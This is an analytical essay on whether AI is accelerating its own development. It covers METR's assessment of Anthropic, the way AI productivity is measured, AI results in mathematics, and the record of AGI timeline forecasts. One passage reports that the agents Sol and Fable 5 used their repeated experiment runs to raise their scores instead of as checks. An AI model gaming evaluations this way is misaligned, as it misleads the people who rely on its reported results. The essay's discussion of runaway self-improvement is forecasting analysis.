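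Kirgis and colleagues suggest getting around this by using AI reviewers to train AI researchers, which could work if AI can recognise good research before it can produce it. In their experiments, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the experts rejected the papers too. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The scores on TASTE suggest that AI reviewers aren't yet reliable enough to train AI researchers.

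### New ideas in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has plainly produced new ideas. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is

f(x, y) = (x + y², y)

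We can undo f with another function of the same kind, g(u, v) = (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for f it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a function of this kind has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another function of this kind can undo it.

Refuting the conjecture takes a function that has a constant determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output, so no other function can reverse it. The counterexample shows that such functions exist for lists of three or more numbers. Anyone with an algebra program can check it by calculating the determinant and trying the two inputs. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force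 search. Fable must therefore have had some way of narrowing the search, which is much of what people mean by insight.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was a larger achievement. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided Claude's approach at first, so we can't credit Claude with all of the judgement involved. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had also worked on the problem since 1859, so the solution can't have been a standard technique that somebody had forgotten to apply.

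These results rule out the strongest form of the missing-insight view, which is that language models can only rearrange what people already know. At least in mathematics, Clark's concession in May that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas is also now out of date.

### Whether mathematical insight carries over to AI research

Fable found a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but Fable 5 found nothing useful in InnovationEval. Selection may explain part of the difference, because people announce the famous problems that AI solves and rarely list the ones it fails to solve. The mathematical results show that AI can have important new ideas, but not how often it does.

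In mathematics, a low success rate is tolerable. If a thousand attempts at a proof fail and one works, the computer discards the failures and keeps the proof. AI research has no such checker, because an idea for training a model shows its value only in experiments, and their results vary by chance. If the true improvement is d and the standard deviation between identical runs is σ, a researcher who accepts the usual risks of error needs roughly

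16 × σ² / d²

runs of both the old method and the new one. An improvement as large as the noise takes about 16 runs of each. If it is half as large, it takes 64.

This is expensive, but search is still feasible in AI research. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an AI's ideas for training is good, and that a proper test takes 3,000 GPU-hours, as much as each model had in InnovationEval. At $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, testing all 1,000 costs $7.5 million, which a frontier company can easily afford. Tests usually allow a 5% chance of accepting a useless idea and a 20% chance of missing a good one, so about 50 useless ideas would pass the first round. A second round would leave two or three of them, and a third would usually leave none. The good idea would survive all three rounds about half the time. The extra rounds would add little to the cost because few ideas reach them.

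This works only if the agents use the repeats as checks. Sol and Fable 5 used theirs to improve their scores, which a company could prevent by having separate software run the final tests. The difference in scale would be harder to overcome. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, as happened with Anthropic's safety experiment, and nobody can afford 16 full-size training runs to find out. Companies can test the best candidates on gradually larger models, but each step up costs more and takes longer, so they need good judgement about which few ideas to carry forward.

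The company also has to decide what the experiments should measure. Speed and accuracy on a fixed test are easy to score, and an AI may well find ways to improve them that people have missed. It is harder to tell whether a model is better at choosing research directions. The company would have to compare the model's choices with those of earlier models, then either wait for the projects' results or rely on experts who often disagree.

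## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Tests like these measure what a model can do when given a problem. A company that uses AI in its own research can look more directly at whether its models are improving faster than they used to and whether AI is the reason. Until late 2026, most of the public evidence on this came from the companies themselves. Then METR, an outside group, spent several weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

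### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they also saw scores for unreleased models and the date on which each model became available to most employees. These dates track progress better than launch dates do, because a model may be in use inside the company well before its launch. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

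Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made evidence of rapid progress valuable to it. But the same evidence brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, so its interests were mixed.

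METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed.

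### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The part of the case that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The main analysis estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. For example, if they had been gaining 10 points a year, they gained 19 that year.

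The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and to assume something about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The period before October 2025 may also have been a slow one for Anthropic, which would inflate the ratio of its later rate to its earlier one. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 13 points a year but it managed only 10 for a while, a later rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the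 measured pace but less than 1.5 times the normal one.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The newer internal models make that reading much less plausible. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic document.

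Most of METR's team judged, from the index and everything else they had seen, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence that Anthropic had sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for how much is much weaker.

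### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

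The interviews show why it is hard to tell how much credit AI deserves. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and much of the evidence METR used to decide between the explanations is missing from the public version.

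Anthropic's stock of chips was still growing, though no faster than before, so chips could still have mattered. The assessment therefore doesn't show how much faster research would go if AI did more of the work while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Forethought's estimates are most uncertain about that case.

METR's conclusion about bottlenecks was more alarming. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This deserves some weight because METR had data and interviews that nobody outside the company normally gets. But the details are redacted, and a bottleneck can be hard to see until work piles up behind it. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described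 "signs of life". So in October 2026, AI was mostly helping people do research faster, which is the mildest kind of self-improvement.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had been publishing numbers on this throughout the year. The earlier ones in the table come from its June essay. The October poll comes from METR's assessment, as Brinsa describes it. The research share comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The two code figures for the third quarter come from Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a report on the company's securities filing.

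| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Researchers' own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median of 130 people) |
| May | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| April to June | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| August | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
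| July to September | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| September | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% |
| October | Staff's estimate of how much faster the best internal model made their own work | 12 times on average |

The 26% figure is the most relevant of these to Clark's forecast because it is meant to measure who directs the work, not just who types it. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's models and measures the share of work done rather than the share of value. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects while people still led all the projects that determine how good the next model is.

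In August, between the dates of the 8-fold and 45-fold figures for code, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements. Anthropic expressed even more uncertainty in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

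The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but it mattered because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

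OpenAI's public statements are harder to turn into a rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman's expectation of an automated AI researcher by 2028. In July, OpenAI still placed its GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding consistent with both companies' statements. He may be right, but we can't tell from a target date and an unmet threshold whether OpenAI's models are improving 1.2 times as fast as before or three times as fast.

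### Why the measures disagree

The figures for autumn 2026 range from 2 to 45, and they could all be correct because they measure different things: the code researchers use, how fast they feel they are working, and benchmark scores, which depend on whether that work led to a better model.

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day, all for work that mattered. With AI, the engineer does twice as much of that work and also produces 600 lines of dashboards, tools and tidying that nobody would previously have paid a person to write. Output in lines has gone up eightfold, while the work that matters has doubled. Something like this happens at Anthropic. In April, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut those errors a thousandfold, but without Claude the company would have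 lived with the errors rather than have an engineer spend four years fixing them.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The later rise to 45 is stronger evidence of this. Even if the company changed how it counts between the two figures, benchmark scores show no comparable jump within a quarter.

Self-reports have different problems. The March poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which removes some of the extra tidying, but Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted the number and asked how the question had been worded and how long people had spent answering it. He said a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. METR (2026)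 similarly criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and a framing likely to affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". October's twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Software outside the AI companies shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

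The comparison with AI development isn't exact. A company that releases another app has to find people who want it, while a company that finds a better way to train models can use it at once, so we should expect less of the activity inside Anthropic to go to waste. But AI researchers also have to decide what is worth finishing, test it and fit it to everything else. They have to wait for training runs too, and writing code faster doesn't shorten those.

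Benchmark progress is the closest of these measures to what matters for self-improvement, since each generation has to be better than the last. But it can also mislead, as METR says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain, and the agents that failed on open research questions earlier in the year were built on models that scored very well on tests with clear answers.

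### How much faster the researchers must be working

METR's twofold figure is the smallest in the set, but the work itself may have changed by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Her argument starts from the fact that models improve partly through better software and partly through more computing power. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to make up the whole difference. Let w be software's share of progress at the old rate and S the overall speed-up. Software must then advance

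1 + (S − 1)/w

times as fast as before. For S = 2 this gives 3 if software had supplied half of the progress, and 2.5 if it had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Better software in turn requires both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows as before, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after some months it takes more effort to keep up the same pace. Cotra therefore arrives at roughly ten times as much research labour. She compares this to putting the researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way.

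Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that staff reported. The agreement is less impressive given METR's uncertainty, because the same calculation then produces a range wide enough to fit most numbers the staff could have given. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires about 2.2 times as much labour, a speed-up of 2 requires about 7 times as much, and a speed-up of 3 requires about 18 times as much, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

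If ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI has to contribute more every month to keep progress at twice the old rate. Progress at Anthropic could therefore stay at that rate for years while its AI became far better at research.

### What each side makes of it

People who expect runaway improvement soon see METR's assessment as strong support for their view. Cotra considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he says the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's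 research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Todd's dates depend on how one extrapolates Claude's share, which was barely above zero in February. A straight line through the February and August figures would take it from 26% in August to 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. But projects differ in difficulty, and Claude presumably began with the ones that suited it best, so the last tenth may take much longer than the first.

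The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam had seen no acceleration as late as September, but he could not then have known the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Forecasters who expected little acceleration in 2026 should raise their estimates at least somewhat.

But people who expect self-improvement without a runaway can accept METR's number and keep their view. Claude writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic, and METR estimates that the models get better about twice as fast. This resembles the pattern Narayanan described at software companies. By Amdahl's law, AI could double the speed by taking over only half of the work. The number fits even more easily with the view that an insight is missing, because people who hold that view would expect today's methods to keep improving at well-specified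 tasks.

Anthropic's policy shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that the company already has. She may be right, but METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been slow. A comparison with the fastest sustained rate would give a lower figure.

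### Telling a step from a slope

One year of faster progress is consistent with at least three different futures. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 20 in the year to October 2026.

| | Year to October 2026 | Year to October 2027 | Year to October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old rate | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting step up | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rate doubles every year | 20 | 40 | 80 |

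Only the last row is runaway improvement, and all three rows have the same first column. One more year of data as precise as METR's should be enough to tell them apart, but not to detect a gentler acceleration, say from 2 times the old rate to 2.5, since the confidence interval around METR's 1.9 already extends to 2.8. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". METR or somebody else would need to add harder benchmarks to the index before AI systems reach the top scores on the current ones, and keep the method fixed so that a change in method isn't mistaken for a change in pace.

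It also helps to measure each company separately. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Once Anthropic dominates the total, growth levels off at Anthropic's rate unless that rate rises. An industry-wide index of AI ability could speed up in the same way if the fastest-improving company took the lead, even if no company's research accelerated.

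Benchmark scores alone can't be used to tell why the pace changed. Chan and colleagues propose a set of measures to be read together, because each has weaknesses. Several are directly relevant to whether the change is a one-time jump or a sustained trend.

- **Researchers' time.** If people increasingly spend their days reviewing AI's work and choosing between its suggestions, the speed-up will level off unless AI takes over those jobs as well.
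- **Headcount.** Progress that keeps accelerating while the number of researchers stays flat is hard to credit to hiring.
- **Distribution of computing power.** This would show how much goes to experiments, to training and to running the AI researchers themselves, and so whether a shortage of chips is beginning to hold research back.
- **Capital share.** This is the part of research spending that goes on capital, such as computing, instead of on people. A steady rise would suggest that machines are replacing research labour and not only assisting it.

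Controlled trials, in which people do some tasks with AI and others without, would give better causal evidence than any of these, but they have become difficult to run. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August but later judged its data too unreliable to show how much this effect had changed. Timing single tasks also works badly when a developer runs several agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses.

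Companies already hold most of the other data, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies could report the sensitive parts to governments in confidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

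## How much weight a confident near-term prediction deserves

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so the newest forecasts can be compared with a long record. The best-known study of that record is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which they gave a 50% chance. If a prediction was about AI slightly weaker or stronger than human level, he used its date without adjusting it.

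The predicted dates varied widely, commonly by fifty years, but many predictions put AI about the same number of years away from when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts' predictions and 13 of 33 non-experts' predictions put it 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

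Predictions may cluster around twenty years because that is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and too far away for anyone to prove them wrong in mid-career. A twenty-year prediction can still be right. If people say "twenty years" every year and AI arrives in 2034, the ones who said it in 2014 were right. But we learn very little about the field from a number that stays the same whatever happens in it.

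### A misread spreadsheet

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for expertise. The study had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" (unexplained expert opinion) instead of a model or an argument. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by field.

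| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The clustering remains after the correction. About 36% of all predictions fell in the 10-to-25-year range, compared with the 16% expected if the 78% that fell within 75 years had been spread evenly. But the tendency is strongest among people trying to build AGI. They may know more than everyone else, or people who expect success soon may be more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, shows the same split among predictions made since 2000, with a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 members.

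The database has another bias that recounting cannot remove, because, as MIRI noted, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. This bias makes the field look more overconfident than it was, and is a reason to add some years to any forecast that somebody volunteers.

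Friedenbach cited the 2012 study when he told people to ignore AI researchers' opinions. He relied most on its finding that experts do no better than non-experts, but that finding turned out to be an error. His own estimate of ten to twenty years also falls almost entirely within the popular range.

### How the dated forecasts have done

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
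| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | 1965 | Wrong |
| Vinge: the singularity between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open for four more years |
| OpenCog's roadmap: full human-level AGI in 2019–2021 | About 2013 | Wrong |
| Friedenbach: a hard takeoff in the 2020s, more likely than not | 2013 | Open for three more years |
| Friedenbach's critic: a machine that programs like a person is at least 20 years off | 2014 | Wrong after about 12 years |
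| Cotra: a longest time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Too low |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | 2026 | Probably too low |

Among the forecasts whose dates have passed, the early ones were too optimistic and the recent ones were too cautious. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it is a reason not to correct every forecast in the same direction.

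Vinge's window, which Smith recalls in a November 2026 article, is harder to score because it is so wide. Suppose that somebody in 1993 gave the predicted event a 90% chance of happening within the window, spread evenly over its 26 years. It hasn't happened in the first 22, so they should now give it a 58% chance of happening in the last four. Somebody who started at 50% should now say 13%. Both have seen the same 22 years, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates comes from their starting confidence.

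Friedenbach's critic correctly called human-level programming within two to five years completely unrealistic, but he was wrong to call twenty years "the bare minimum". He was right about OpenCog, so he understood the mechanism even though he got the date wrong.

Friedenbach could end up in the opposite position. If a hard takeoff happens in 2028 or 2029, his forecast will count as a success, even though the takeoff will have come from language models and owe nothing to OpenCog. That success would justify less trust in him than it seems to, because we rely on a forecaster's next prediction when the reasoning behind the last one worked, and his reasoning was a schedule for a design that nobody finished. He would still deserve some credit for being right about language. We have to score the date and the mechanism separately to see which part of a forecast was right, and we can only do that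 if the forecaster names a mechanism in advance.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project to forecast how AI will develop. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had some standing to try this because in 2021 he had written a similar scenario for the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the earlier scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of its first four years, but the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

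The AI Futures Project publishes its old predicted dates, which few forecasters do. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
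| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the early figures are reconstructed from answers to slightly different questions, but the table shows that neither forecaster had a median of 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI comes after 2028 or never is 63%. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become.

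During 2026 the dates moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the AI Futures Project added a simple way to calculate the date. Let u be how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers, and assume that u − 1 keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Then

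months to wait = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) / (u now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up was 2, that the speed-up needed was 20, and that the doubling time was five months. These estimates give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months.

Methods based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. The group admits it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views. Lifland also adds time to the model's forecast to allow for possible mistakes in it. He did the same in 2025, when the model's median date for a superhuman coder was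 December 2028 and his own was 2030. He thinks 2030 now looks like the better estimate.

The group also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In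 August, Kokotajlo's forecast had been the most aggressive of the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, and even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given that less than a 4% chance. In August, the effect of AI on research was further behind the scenario than the other measures were, but by November it was five months ahead. Either research sped up very suddenly or the group had been measuring it badly, and either is a good reason to treat the new dates as uncertain.

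Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This step is doubtful because a model that assigned a probability of under 4% to what happened probably has something wrong with it, and the remaining futures are its most extreme ones. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, are easier to trust because their assumptions are easy to see.

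Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and later decided that people were overreacting. He argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI research can be automated, but not of how easily an automated researcher could go on to build AI that beats experts at everything else. Building such AI may require data from other fields, which take time to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

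### Multiplying through the steps

A quick check on any forecast is whether the confidence in the conclusion fits the confidence in the steps. The first of the argument's five steps is partly a choice about what to watch for. If we give each of the other four an 80% chance, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Someone who finds every step likely should therefore think the whole argument probably fails. Lifland similarly says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that each specific detail of a scenario is unlikely to come true.

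Multiplying the four 80% chances is exact if each is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones hold. It goes wrong when someone estimates each step separately and multiplies as though they were independent. If four steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how they are related. In this argument they probably tend to hold together, because they all depend on how good AI becomes at research. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it becomes very good. If it does, each step independently has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 57.5% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all four is 53%, compared with 41% if the steps were unrelated.

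The 41% product is also only the chance that the argument holds, and runaway improvement could happen in some other way. Byrnes rejects the claim that all the components exist but still expects a sudden jump after a new insight. If there were a 25% chance of runaway improvement even when the argument failed, the total would be 41% plus a quarter of the remaining 59%, or about 56%. A critic can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, since ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%.

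### Counting the years of failure

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have. Before the first trial, the rule treats every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field at the Dartmouth conference in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 12% chance (10/81) of success in the next ten years and a 22% chance (20/91) in the next twenty. In 2013, the same rule would have given Friedenbach's takeoff a 22% chance of happening by the end of 2029, while he gave it more than 50%.

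The rule uses only the count, so it gives the same answer whether AI made no progress last year or proved the Riemann hypothesis. The count is also debatable. If we start counting from modern deep learning in 2010, the figures become 37% and 54%.

A year in the 1970s, with few researchers and tiny computers, also counts for as much as 2026. We could count units of effort instead. If effort doubles every D years and has done so for a long time, the chance of success within T years is roughly

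1 − 2^(−T/D)

With a doubling every ten years, this gives a 50% chance for the next decade. But it would also have given 50% for each of the five decades since 1976, which implies only about a 3% chance of five failures in a row. Counting years gives about a 30% chance of the same fifty-year wait, so it fits the record better. Neither method accounts for the recent sharp rise in AI spending. A reasonable starting point for the next ten years is therefore a probability between an eighth and a half, and any further adjustment has to come from evidence about AI itself.

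### What one outcome can show

Forecasters often score one another with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

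Someone whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. It would take nearly 400 independent forecasts of this kind to show reliably that the forecaster does better than chance, so a single prediction about 2028 can't show it, whether or not it comes true.

Forecasts of smaller, earlier events can build a track record faster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters as a group had slightly overestimated benchmark scores. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than others. But two people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean, as Lifland does with the company Mechanize. A good record on benchmarks therefore supports only part of a forecast about self-improvement.

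### Detailed plans

A plan with named parts and a schedule is rightly more persuasive than a bare date, but people have written such plans since AI research began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the Dartmouth conference. The organisers proposed to study how machines could use language, form concepts and "improve themselves", and thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

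How much a plan should raise our estimate depends on how often people write equally convincing plans that fail. Suppose a plan as convincing as Friedenbach's would exist in 80% of the cases where AGI was ten years away and in 40% of the cases where it wasn't. The plan then doubles the odds, which raises Laplace's 12% to about 22%, a meaningful increase but still well short of "more likely than not".

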